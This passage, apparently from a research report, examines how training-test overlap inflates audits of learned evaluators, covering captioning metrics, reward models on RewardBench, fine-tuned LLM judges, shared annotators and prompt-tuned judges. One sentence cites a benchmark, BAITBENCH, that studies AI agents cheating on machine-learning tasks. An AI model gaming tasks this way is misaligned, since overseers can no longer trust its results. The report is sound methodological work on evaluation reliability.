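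The inflation on copied samples grew by about two points with each epoch, so its size in any one training run depends on when training stops. Hirano and colleagues' procedure stops training when tau on a validation set no longer improves, and keeps the best version. In the audit, that validation score varied by at most half a point between the epochs of a run. A tiny fluctuation could therefore decide whether Pearl stopped after two epochs or four, which makes the size of the inflation nearly arbitrary.

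### Cross-fitting as a test for memorising

Retraining with and without the copies takes a lot of compute, and it changes the training data. Cross-fitting, in which several models each train without one part of the data, can measure the effect of the copies without removing anything from the dataset as a whole. It is usually used to get predictions on data that a model did not train on, but Zhang and colleagues used it to detect this effect.

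They divided the images of a training set into five parts and trained five models, each without one part. For any duplicated test sample, one model has never seen its image, and the other four have trained on it along with its label. All five learned in the same way from equally large amounts of data, so a consistent difference in how well they score such samples comes from having seen them. With *u* for the scores from models that had not seen a sample, and *v* with subscripts 1 to 4 for those that had, the effect within a group *g* is:

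$$E_g = \frac{\tau_g(v_1) + \tau_g(v_2) + \tau_g(v_3) + \tau_g(v_4)}{4} - \tau_g(u)$$

The formula computes tau for each of the four models and then averages the four results. Averaging the models' scores first would create an ensemble, and ensembles tend to order captions better than single models do, whether or not the models have memorised anything.

Images outside the training set provide a check on the method. None of the five models has an advantage on them, so the effect should be zero. The measured effect stayed within 0.4 points of zero.

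Zhang and colleagues applied the test to learners that differ greatly in capacity. Ridge regression multiplies each feature of a captioned image by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Here it had 9,984 features. The three-layer network read the same features but had about 26 million weights. Both learned from Polaris's training set, and the auditors tested them on the Nebula test samples that this set contains:

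| | Label not seen | Label seen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 43.0 | 48.6 | 5.6 |
| Three-layer network | 41.6 | 63.0 | 21.4 |

The network was slightly worse than the regression on samples that neither had seen, but appeared 14.4 points better on samples that both had seen. A team that compared them on a contaminated test set would therefore choose the weaker evaluator, just as it would choose a judge that had memorised the labels over one that gives the majority view.

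Even the regression gained 5.6 points, more than the differences that captioning papers usually report between metrics. Copied labels can therefore inflate a simple model's score too, though by less than a more complex model's.

### Why repeated copies and a large model go together

Pearl and DENEB both trained on the Polaris test ratings, so the labels themselves can't explain why one gained so much more than the other. But Pearl's training set, Spica, has a separate entry for each rating, so Pearl trains on each copied Polaris pair an average of 6.4 times per epoch, whereas DENEB's training set, Nebula, includes each pair only once.

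To see whether repetition matters apart from the choice of metric, the auditors held the learner fixed and changed the training set. The gains on duplicated samples were:

| Training set → test set | Entries per copied pair | Ridge regression | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula → Polaris | 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Spica → Polaris | 6.4 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Polaris → Spica | 6.4 | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| Polaris → Nebula | 6.4 | 5.6 | 21.4 |

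The top two rows use the same test set. Moving from one entry per pair to 6.4 raised the network's gain from 3.2 to 8.4 points but didn't change the regression's. Repetition seems to help a model memorise only if the model has enough capacity. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Spica's training set is also about twelve times the size of Nebula's and the two contain somewhat different copies.

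The bottom two rows are for the same training set and mostly the same pairs, but the gain is about twice as large on the Nebula test set as on Spica's. This is probably because the test sets store ratings differently. A model that has seen all the ratings of a caption can learn to reproduce their average, which is the label in Nebula. Spica's labels are single ratings, which scatter around the average and limit how high any tau can go.

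So the percentage of copied samples is a poor guide to how much copying inflates the score. Half of the Polaris test set was in DENEB's training data, with little effect, but only a quarter of the Nebula test set was in Polaris's training data, and the network gained more than 21 points on those samples.

### The comparisons that copies affect

Zhang and colleagues do not say that the published results for Polos, DENEB, Pearl or Rigel are wrong. The paper that introduced each metric tested it only on sets that had 0.1% or less of their contents in the metric's training data. Hirano and colleagues, for example, reported Pearl's results on Nebula and several older benchmarks but not on Polaris, where overlap with the training data would have been a problem. When the auditors repeated the published measurements, most of their results were within half a point of the originals.

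The problem arises in comparisons across collections, in two ways. The first is when an older metric serves as the baseline on a newer test set. The papers on DENEB, Pearl and Rigel all compare their metrics with Polos on the Nebula test set, a quarter of which is in Polos's training data. When the auditors retrained Polos with and without the copies, the version trained with them scored 1.69 points higher on that test set. *DENEB* reports a lead over Polos of at most 0.4 points there. Any inflation would have raised Polos's score, so DENEB's true lead may be larger than reported. It may also be unchanged, since Zhang and colleagues found no significant inflation in the version of Polos that its developers released.

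Audit labels can also enter the training data when a model is trained on several collections at once. In *EXPERT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on the training sets of Polaris and Nebula together, merging the pairs they noticed in both collections. They tested on each collection's test split "to ensure no overlap with the training data". Each test split is separate from its own collection's training set, but Nebula's training set contains part of Polaris's test set, and Polaris's contains part of Nebula's. Zhang and colleagues found 13,111 of the 26,122 Polaris test samples in EXPERT's training files, and 806 of the 3,298 Nebula ones.

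Nobody has retrained EXPERT without the copies, so it is unknown whether they raised its scores. EXPERT led FLEUR, an earlier judge that also works without reference captions, by 2.8 points on Polaris and 3.2 on Nebula, compared with 1.5 on Composite and 0.7 on Flickr8k-CF, which are both older benchmarks. Memorising would produce this pattern, but so would training on similar captions and similar raters without any copies. Merging the repeats should have limited any memorising, since each copied pair then appeared only once per training pass.

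### Five rules and a new ranking

Zhang and colleagues turned their findings into a protocol for comparing captioning metrics:

1. Rank a learned metric on a test set only if its training data contain no sample of that set. If the released version fails this condition, retrain it on deduplicated data. If that is impossible, list the score without a rank.
2. Report tau over all samples and again over the samples above the lowest human score. Where pairs have several ratings, also report how often the metric prefers the caption that people prefer for the same image.
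3. Test metrics against each other on the same resampled images, correct for the number of comparisons, and name the metrics that the test cannot separate from the leader.
4. Train each learned metric at least three times and state the rule for choosing the saved version.
5. Show how well a held-out human rating does on the same samples, as a point of orientation and not as a ceiling.

The first rule, which deals with label reuse, excludes all copies because nobody can tell beforehand which model will memorise them. To make the rule practical, the auditors released lists of the duplicated samples for every training and test set.

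The second rule needs some explanation. About a quarter of the samples in the recent test sets have the lowest possible score, mostly because the caption belongs to a different picture. Spotting these is easy. Putting the remaining captions in order is hard, and tau mixes the two abilities in fixed proportions:

$$\tau_c(\text{all}) = w_{\text{det}}\,(2\,\text{AUC} - 1) + w_{\text{rank}}\,\tau_c(A)$$

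AUC is the chance that the metric scores a randomly chosen acceptable caption above a randomly chosen lowest-score one, and *A* is the set of samples above the lowest score. The weights depend only on the make-up of the test set, and on Polaris they are 0.45 and 0.55. The best-ranked metric on Polaris has an AUC of 0.967 and a tau of 0.335 above the lowest score, which gives 0.42 + 0.18, or about 0.60. So about 70% of its agreement with people comes from spotting obvious mismatches, which recent metrics all do about equally well.

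Only 3% of the Polaris samples that Spica duplicates have the lowest score, so the copied labels almost entirely affect the harder part of the task, which is ranking acceptable captions. Pearl therefore improved at the ability on which metrics still differ.

The auditors ranked 33 metrics under these rules. Three open vision-language models, prompted as judges and never trained on the human scores, took the top places on all three recent test sets. On Polaris they scored between 60.08 and 60.49 when the prompt included human-written reference captions. Pearl came twelfth with 57.61. It would have scored 61.32 with the copies in its training data, and would have finished above every ranked metric in 99.8% of resampled test sets.

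A ridge regression placed fourth on each recent test set, ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl. The comparison slightly favors the regression, because on Polaris the fourth-placed version was trained on Polaris's own training set, while Pearl was trained on the deduplicated Spica data. When the regression was trained on that Spica data too, it scored 57.10, slightly below Pearl. Pearl also placed third on the older benchmark Flickr8k-Expert, so its twelfth place doesn't show that the metric is weak overall.

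The judges lead only when Rigel is left out. Its makers released only a finished model, trained on all of Spica, and under the first rule it gets no rank on the recent test sets. With references, it scored 62.01 on Polaris, above all three judges. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that copies produced Rigel's lead, but their indirect method recovered only about half of Pearl's known inflation, so it could have missed a few points. The exclusion looks too strict on Nebula, where Rigel beat the best judge by 1.65 points. Spica's training set contains only four of Nebula's 3,298 test samples, too few to account for that margin. It also contains the images from a further 39% of the test samples, with other captions, and the audit could not show whether sharing an image matters.

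The judges may also have been trained on the photographs and reference captions, and no one outside the companies that built the judges knows exactly what their training data included. That data is much less likely to have included the human scores, which are the labels that would compromise the audit.

### Audits of other learned metrics

The closest parallel comes from metrics that predict how good an image or a video looks to people. Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe (2020), in *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features*, reimplemented several published metrics whose results were far ahead of the field. One of them, DeepBIQ, works in two stages. A neural network first learns to sort images into five bands of quality, and a simpler model then learns to predict ratings from the network's internal features. The published description never made clear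 that both stages used the same split. Götz-Hahn and colleagues ran it both ways and compared the rank correlation with human ratings on test images:

| Dataset | Published | Test images kept out of both stages | Test images used in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE-in-the-wild | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| TID2013 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

DeepBIQ's code was not public, so the leak is an inference, but few other mistakes would reproduce both published figures so closely. The inflation is far larger than Pearl's. The network in the leaking version trained until it fitted all its labels, whereas Pearl's training stopped after a few passes.

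Near-duplicates can inflate validation accuracy, as they did for two video metrics in the same study. The metrics' developer pooled frames from many clips, gave each frame its clip's rating, and split the pool at random into training and validation frames. Neighbouring frames of a clip look almost the same and carry the same label, but a pixel hash would treat them as different images. The network classified more than 95% of the validation frames correctly. When Götz-Hahn and colleagues kept all frames from a clip on the same side of the split, accuracy on test clips was 46.5%, while always guessing the most common rating band would have scored 41.1%. Splitting by source avoids this problem, and they also did it for TID2013, which contains many distorted versions of a few photographs.

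No comparable audit of learned metrics for translation or summarization appears to exist. The nearest recent work in translation, *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026), studies systems that translate, not metrics that grade translations. Five models scored 29 to 47 points higher on contaminated test sentences than on clean ones in BLEU, which measures word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100. Splitting by source, which removed every training sentence from the documents used in the test, still left 8 of 16 copied test translations in the training data, because stock phrases recur across many papyri. A careful audit needs both splitting by source and matching by content, because each catches copies the other misses.

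Developers of translation metrics usually guard against copied labels by separating training and test data by year. Much of their human data comes from WMT, a yearly conference that collects ratings of new translations. *COMET-poly* (2025) trained on ratings up to 2023 and tested on 2024, and *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) generally reserved the 2024 ratings for validation. *MetricX-24* (2024) also dropped one set of English–Chinese ratings from training because it used the equivalent data, with ratings from a different scheme, for evaluation. Separating by year should prevent most copying if each year's texts are new, but checking that would require matching content, as Zhang and colleagues did for captions.

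At least one summarization dataset makes it easy to train and audit a metric on the same labels. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes the dataset's 22,000 human annotations, covering 28 systems, as both a benchmark for metrics and a resource for training them.

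## Shared prompts, shared annotators and shared sources

Even when an audit set contains no labels copied from the training set, its items can be more similar to the training data than those the evaluator will judge later. Preference datasets often contain several comparisons for each prompt, hundreds of labels from each annotator and responses from a short list of models. A random split assigns each comparison separately, so prompts, annotators and models that many comparisons share end up in both sets. Suppose each prompt has four comparisons and a team holds out a random fifth of the comparisons for the audit. The chance that an audit comparison shares its prompt with at least one training comparison is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. For an annotator with hundreds of labels, overlap is practically certain.

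The problem is also common outside evaluators. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies how AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, cites a 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found that one of the most frequent kinds of leakage is having samples from the same source in both the training and test sets.

An audit item may share a prompt with a few training items, an annotator with hundreds, and a collection process with the whole dataset. These links weaken in that order, but a weaker link can have a larger effect if an evaluator relies on it heavily.

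### The same prompt with different responses

An evaluator trained on a prompt may have learned things that help it judge any response to that prompt. For example, it can learn from the labels which final answer to a maths problem is right, or whether raters wanted a short reply or a careful one to a request for advice. Splitting the comparisons at random doesn't prevent this, because the same prompt can still appear in both the training and audit sets.

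Comparisons are most closely linked when they also share responses. If a person ranks four responses, A to D, from best to worst, the ranking yields six comparisons. A random split may put "A beats B" and "B beats C" in the training set and "A beats C" in the audit set. The third label follows from the other two, and because all three come from the same ranking, a mistake in it can affect both sets.

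In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of shared prompts using questions with checkable answers. For each question, they sampled responses from several language models and paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model. They fine-tuned three open models to pick the correct response, then tested each judge on new responses to its training questions and on responses to questions it had not seen. A judge had to choose correctly in both orders of the two responses, so random guessing would score 25%.

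The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, had these results on competition maths:

| Training recipe | Seen questions, new responses | New questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 38.0% | −0.3 |
| Imitating correct verdicts | 50.1% | 47.7% | 2.4 |
| Contrasting correct and incorrect verdicts | 79.1% | 69.7% | 9.4 |
| Both | 81.3% | 71.1% | 10.2 |

The first row shows that the two sets of questions were about equally hard, so the gaps in the other rows come from training on the questions. Across all three models, 17 of 18 such comparisons on the maths problems had a positive gap, with a median of 4.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the gaps ranged from 1.1 to 4.5 points.

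The judges probably memorised the answers to the questions, since the labels came from checked answers and contained no annotator noise to memorise. Open-ended prompts have no single right answer to memorise, so the gap for human preferences could well be smaller. It could also be larger if what people want varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

Whether the seen-question figure is too high depends on what the judge will grade. Some benchmarks ask every new model the same fixed questions. A judge built for such a benchmark will only read responses to those questions, so 81.3% is the better prediction. For a judge that will grade answers to whatever users ask, that figure is about ten points too high. A team building that kind of judge can keep all the comparisons for a prompt together, in either the training set or the audit set. This stops shared prompts from inflating the figure, except where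 two prompts ask the same thing in different words.

### The overlap between Skywork-Reward and RewardBench

In the best-known case of shared prompts, from 2024, the scores moved in the opposite direction from what was expected. The case involved RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and a model gets the item right if it scores the chosen response higher. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) described two reward models that ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. While they were writing the report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

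The overlap may have arisen without anyone copying the benchmark. The overlapping prompts were in Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset made by giving the language model Llama 3.1 405B only the opening of a conversation and having it write both the user's question and the answer. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had trained on these prompts and was reproducing them. RewardBench had also taken some items from earlier collections, whose prompts partly came from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

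Liu and colleagues counted the matches in their data and in two other widely used training sets. They used a script from the leaderboard's maintainers that searches for shared runs of 7 to 13 words:

| Training set | Training prompts that match | Benchmark prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

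Version 0.2 of the dataset omits every Magpie Ultra pair whose prompt matched a benchmark prompt. This removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but two-thirds of the affected benchmark prompts still had a match in the remaining data.

After retraining on version 0.2, the smaller model's average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3. If the overlap had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. Liu and colleagues then deleted all the remaining matches, and the results were almost the same as for version 0.2.

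They suggest that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences at odds with the benchmark's, so removing them helped the models. They left a close examination of the pairs to future work, but the idea is plausible given how the pairs were labeled. Llama wrote five responses to each prompt, and another reward model, ArmoRM, scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the chosen and rejected ones, without any person choosing between them. ArmoRM scored 90.8 on RewardBench but only 76.8 on its category of difficult chat questions, so some of ArmoRM's labels on similar prompts were probably wrong by the benchmark's standard.

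Chance could also explain a rise of half a point. Liu and colleagues give one score per model and version, with no repeated training runs, and the category scores moved in both directions. On the difficult chat questions, the smaller model gained 1.1 points and the larger one lost 1.5. The retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop, which may have contributed to the rise.

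The overlap could still have inflated the original scores slightly, if deleting bad labels raised scores more than losing familiar prompts lowered them. A control like the matched removal in the captioning audit would have separated the two effects. Comparing scores on the 673 matched benchmark prompts with scores on the rest would also have done so, but Liu and colleagues published scores only by category.

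Many of the matches may also have been trivial. Version 0.1 had eight matching training prompts for every affected benchmark prompt, which suggests that the script often picked up stock phrases. Liu and colleagues read the matching prompts and saw no obvious difference from the others. More overlap also did not go with higher scores. Preference 700K had the most matches, but the same two base models scored only 86.9 and 88.1 after training on it. The datasets also differ in many other ways, however.

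The overlap therefore probably had little effect on the scores, most likely because the overlapping prompts came without the benchmark's labels. The case is weak evidence about reusing human labels, because ArmoRM labelled 73% of the training pairs and people labelled only 17%. If people had labelled responses to the same prompts for both the training set and the benchmark, the two sets of labels would have had more in common.

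### Doubts about reward-model benchmarks since 2024

Later work has found other reasons to distrust high scores on RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) says the benchmark is no longer relevant for the best reward models, partly because they score above 95% and partly because its items contain artifacts.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) shows how much one artifact in RewardBench affects accuracy. In the benchmark's maths items, every chosen response puts its final answer in a typeset box, and every rejected response puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. They then tested ten leading reward models on items altered in 28 such ways, most of which kept the meaning intact, and found substantial drops across model types and sizes. In one example, the larger Skywork model reversed its preference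 after a few words changed, even though this version was trained on the cleaned data.

These drops look more like general brittleness than evidence that the models had memorised the benchmark. A model that relied on remembered wording should lose the most points when items are paraphrased. But a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way lost 5.0 points on the ordinary chat items when they were paraphrased and 15.9 points under the other changes, such as added quotation marks and typing errors. Lambert also warns that unstable scores on altered questions do not confirm contamination, which is hard to prove when developers keep their training data secret.

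Some researchers now choose data to try to avoid the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) drew on validation sets, which developers usually leave out of training, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) switched to unseen prompts written by people. These choices make shared prompts less likely in new results, but they can't show how much shared prompts raised earlier results.

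### The same annotators

Labels from the same person reflect that person's habits. Suppose a team hires one annotator, who picks the longer response 80% of the time, while people in general pick it 60% of the time. A judge that always chooses the longer response would agree with 80% of the annotator's labels on new prompts, but only 60% of other people's. The team would need labels from other people to detect this 20-point gap, because splitting the data randomly or by prompt still tests the judge on the same annotator's labels.

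Using several annotators partly cancels out their individual quirks, but the audit is still less precise than its number of items suggests. Suppose a judge's agreement with individual annotators has a standard deviation of five points. In an audit with five annotators, the choice of annotators alone then contributes a standard error of about 2.2 points (5/√5), which labelling more items won't reduce.

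Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models learn the habits of the people behind a dataset. They used three collections of language-understanding questions that crowd workers had written, and fine-tuned the same model, BERT-base, on each. In their first experiment they added an identifier for the worker to each question:

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
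|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Giving the model the writer's identifier therefore helped it answer questions, although the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. A model may not need the identifier if it can recognise writers from their text. Geva and colleagues also trained BERT to tell the five most productive workers apart by their text alone. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MNLI.

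The third experiment comes closest to an audit. Geva and colleagues held out everything written by a group of five less productive workers, trained on the rest, and compared accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +6.5 points on CommonsenseQA and from −4.6 to +2.5 on MNLI. The OpenBookQA groups had written only about 44 to 131 questions each, so the individual figures are rough, but a drop in all five groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

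Holding out a single productive worker lowered accuracy in about half the cases. One explanation is that some people write harder questions than others. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out worker's questions into the training set and removed other questions to keep its size constant. If the worker's questions were merely hard, adding a few of them to training should have made little difference. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all the top workers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MNLI, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and depends less on a few people.

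These numbers don't apply directly to preference labels. Geva and colleagues' workers wrote the questions, so the model could learn their style from the text. People who label preferences usually choose between responses written by language models, so their own style isn't in the text unless they also wrote the prompts. An evaluator can still learn their average taste, as in the example of the annotator who likes long answers, but it has less information about whose label it is predicting.

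*HelpSteer3-Preference* makes a newer argument about preference data, in which the shared annotator is a model. GPT-4 chose the better response for some of RewardBench's difficult chat prompts, and the paper argues that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The Skywork training set shared some prompts with RewardBench and also contained 8,504 pairs labelled by GPT-4. Removing the matching prompts did not remove the shared annotator.

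Geva and colleagues recommend that different people supply the training and test data. That is right if the evaluator is meant to represent people in general. But a company that wants a judge to reproduce one expert's decisions should audit it on new labels from that expert, because another person's labels wouldn't measure how well the judge matches the expert.

### The same collection process

Even when the two halves of a dataset have different prompts and annotators, they share the same labelling instructions, the same models that wrote the responses and the same rules for assembling pairs. An evaluator can learn any regularity that these produce. For example, if one step in building the dataset puts every correct answer in a box, an evaluator that looks for boxes will do well on both halves and fail on data from elsewhere.

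Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, a different team from the one behind *EUDAIMONIA*, compared four fine-tuned judges on their own test sets and on other people's. They also ran GPT-4 on the same items, which helps to separate a weak judge from a hard test. All figures are percentages except Prometheus's results on its own test, which are correlations:

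| Judge | Who labelled training data | Who labelled own test | Own test | GPT-4 on that test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 82.4 | 84.2 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM | GPT-3.5 | People | 69.0 | 75.8 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J | People | People | 53.6 | 56.9 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 53.2 |

GPT-4 scored 66.9% on MT-Bench, 18 points ahead of JudgeLM and 15 ahead of Auto-J. On their own tests, JudgeLM trailed GPT-4 by less than 2 points and Auto-J by 3.

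Some of that growth has causes other than familiar data. MT-Bench contains conversations with several turns, and all four judges had trained on single exchanges. Format alone can sharply reduce accuracy. Prometheus, which had been trained to grade one answer at a time, picked the better of two answers on JudgeLM's test only 24.6% of the time. When Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades, it reached 54.2%.

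JudgeLM and PandaLM were built for the same format, so each can be tested on the other's data without this problem. JudgeLM trailed GPT-4 by 7.6 points on PandaLM's test and 1.9 on its own. PandaLM trailed GPT-4 by 17.8 points on JudgeLM's test and 6.8 on its own. GPT-4 had an advantage on JudgeLM's test because it supplied the labels, which makes PandaLM's deficit there look worse and JudgeLM's result on that test more impressive.

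The home advantage also seems to depend on who did the labelling. On the tests of JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, where the same kind of annotator labelled both the training and test data, the home judge beat the other three. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's labels but tested on human ones, and Auto-J beat it by three points on its own test. Prometheus even predicted GPT-4's scores better than a newer version of GPT-4 did. This is weak evidence at most, because there are only four judges and they differ in size, but it suggests that part of a judge's apparent skill at a task is skill at imitating a particular labeller.

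Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers specific to their training data. They trained a much smaller model, DeBERTa, on JudgeLM's data, and it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, about one point below JudgeLM. Its verdicts were much more similar to those of larger models trained on the same labels than to GPT-4's. The fine-tuned judges also did badly on LLMBar, where the worse response often looks better. On LLMBar's four adversarial parts, they were right 17% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Preferring the more polished response may have worked on data from the same source as their training set, and a test split from that source could not show that this shortcut fails elsewhere.

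The experiment by Singh and colleagues separates two parts of a shared source more cleanly. They trained some judges only on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones, again with both seen and new questions. This gives the four combinations that Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, define for reward models: both the prompts and the response models are familiar, only one of them is, or neither is. For the 24-billion-parameter judge trained with both recipes, the results on maths were:

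| Test items | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Seen questions, same response models | 41.0% | 76.9% |
| New questions, same response models | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| Seen questions, newer response models | 37.7% | 71.9% |
| New questions, newer response models | 38.0% | 65.2% |

A random split of the training data would give a figure like the one in the first row. A team that uses the judge on new questions and next year's models should expect a figure like the one in the last row, which is 11.7 points lower. About three of those points reflect harder items, since the judge also did worse on the newer responses before any training. The rest of the gap arises because the judge does better on questions and response models it saw in training.

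Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the newer models' responses. These judges did 0.3 to 7.6 points better than judges trained on the older responses when both were tested on the newer models' answers to new questions. Splitting the data by prompt does not remove this advantage from the audit figure, so a team that expects its response models to change also has to hold out entire models.

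### Training on the audited task

A judge's score can be fair even if the judge does well only on its own kind of data. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, argues that training on the test set is clearly wrong, but that training on the test task can be a legitimate way to get better at it. He was writing about chatbots on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where visitors vote for the better of two answers and some companies had collected far more of the votes than others. The Arena tests models on fresh data, so a chatbot trained on old votes is still scored on new ones.

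The distinction applies to evaluators too. A company that needs a judge for customer-service replies should train it on customer-service replies labelled under the same guidelines its annotators will use later. If the audit uses new conversations, a score of 85% soundly predicts the judge's performance on that work, even if the judge is poor at grading essays. The audit would be compromised if its conversations or labels had entered the training data, or if the judge could exploit prompts that appear in both the training and audit data but won't recur in later use.

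Training on the task limits what an evaluator's score can show. JudgeLM's 82.4% was a fair result on data like its training data, but it isn't evidence that JudgeLM can replace GPT-4 in general. Training on the task also makes comparisons between evaluators harder to interpret. In the captioning audit, the ridge regression lost its lead over Pearl on the Polaris test once both had the same training data. For the Arena, Dominguez-Olmedo proposes releasing all the data so that every developer can train on the task equally. The equivalent for evaluators would be to fine-tune all the candidates on the same task data before ranking them.

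### Preference leakage

*Preference leakage* is a different problem from these, despite the similar name. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a judge that favours a model because that model was trained on text written by the judge or a closely related model. In one experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each wrote training text for a copy of the small model Mistral-7B, then judged both copies on two benchmarks. On average over the judges and benchmarks, a judge gave the copy trained on its own text a win rate 23.6% above the mean of both judges' win rates for that copy. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the pair, the effect was close to zero. In preference leakage, information passes from the judge to the model under evaluation, whereas in an audit with reused labels it passes from the audit data to the judge. Preference leakage can occur without human labels, so dividing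 them more carefully will not prevent it. An independent human audit can detect it if the audit set includes enough responses from models trained on the judge's text.

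## Tuning and choosing a judge on the labels that later certify it

A prompted judge can fit its audit labels without training. Rewriting the prompt, choosing examples, setting a threshold and picking among candidate judges all use human labels, so the judge's agreement with those labels is likely to be higher than its agreement with new ones.

### How tuning absorbs the labels

*PromptOps* (2026) notes that each revised prompt can expose new failures. These lead to further changes. Most changes improve the judge's grading generally, but some only fit it to a labeling mistake. Suppose an annotator mistakenly passes a reply that contains an invented date. The judge fails it, so the developer adds "ignore small errors in dates" to the prompt. The judge now agrees with that label, but it will wrongly pass the next invented date.

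Software can tune a prompt too. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used an optimizer from DSPy, a package for tuning prompts, with 30 human-labelled answers. The optimizer took few-shot examples from 20 of them, and the judge's alignment with people on the other 10 rose from 0.80 to 0.86. On one criterion, completeness, the number of disagreements fell from seven to five. The paper then used this judge for all its remaining tests. Keeping ten answers away from the optimizer was right, but a gain this small on so few answers could easily be luck.

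The choice of examples can greatly affect a judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, examples with mostly positive labels raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 points on NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about videos, without improving the judge's agreement with people. The paper recommends reporting the mean and spread over at least four draws of examples. A team that tries four draws and reports only the best one has used the labels to select its judge.

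### DeepSeek and Kimi at Charles University

A September 2026 study from Charles University in Prague, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, compared a judge's agreement with the labels used to tune it against its agreement with held-out labels. The study tested whether language models describe facts less faithfully when the facts contradict what they learned in training. Nine models turned short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. The facts were true, fictional or counterfactual, such as a battle of 1620 moved to 2013. The judge rated all 102,492 sentences for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5.

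The researchers built the judge in five steps:

1. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview with a first version of the prompt and used its scores to pick a varied sample of 540 sentences.
2. Four of them labelled the sample without seeing DeepSeek's scores.
3. They revised the prompt repeatedly to bring DeepSeek's scores closer to the human labels.
4. They froze the prompt and labelled another 108 sentences.
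5. They ran DeepSeek and four other judges with the final prompt on both samples.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, tuning sample | Weighted kappa, held-out sample | Exact agreement, tuning | Exact agreement, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
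| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

Only DeepSeek, the model used for tuning, got much worse on the held-out sentences. The researchers read this as a sign of overfitting.

### How strong the case for overfitting is

The other four judges are the best evidence for that reading. They used the same prompt on the same sentences, and all four gave the exact human score more often on the held-out sample than on the tuning sample. The held-out sentences were therefore not harder in general, and their labels were not noisier.

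The rules in the prompt worked on new sentences when those judges applied them, so the overfitting must lie in how DeepSeek in particular responded to the wording. The final prompt contains eight worked examples and many narrow rules, some of which look like repairs for particular mistakes. DeepSeek was also unusually sensitive to changes in the prompt, and such sensitivity gives a judge's developers more ways to fit the labels by accident. When the Charles University team added one line saying whether the facts were true, fictional or counterfactual, 23.5% of DeepSeek's scores changed, compared with 11.1% when they ran the same prompt twice. For Kimi the figures were 11.1% and 8.9%.

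The size of the fall is much less certain, because 108 sentences is a small sample. DeepSeek's exact agreement fell by 6.7 points, which is about 1.3 standard errors. The drop of 0.205 in weighted kappa looks more reliable, at a little over two standard errors if weighted kappa has roughly the sampling error of an ordinary correlation. But DeepSeek's scores also vary from run to run. Two runs of one prompt on the same 540 sentences gave kappas of 0.592 and 0.568.

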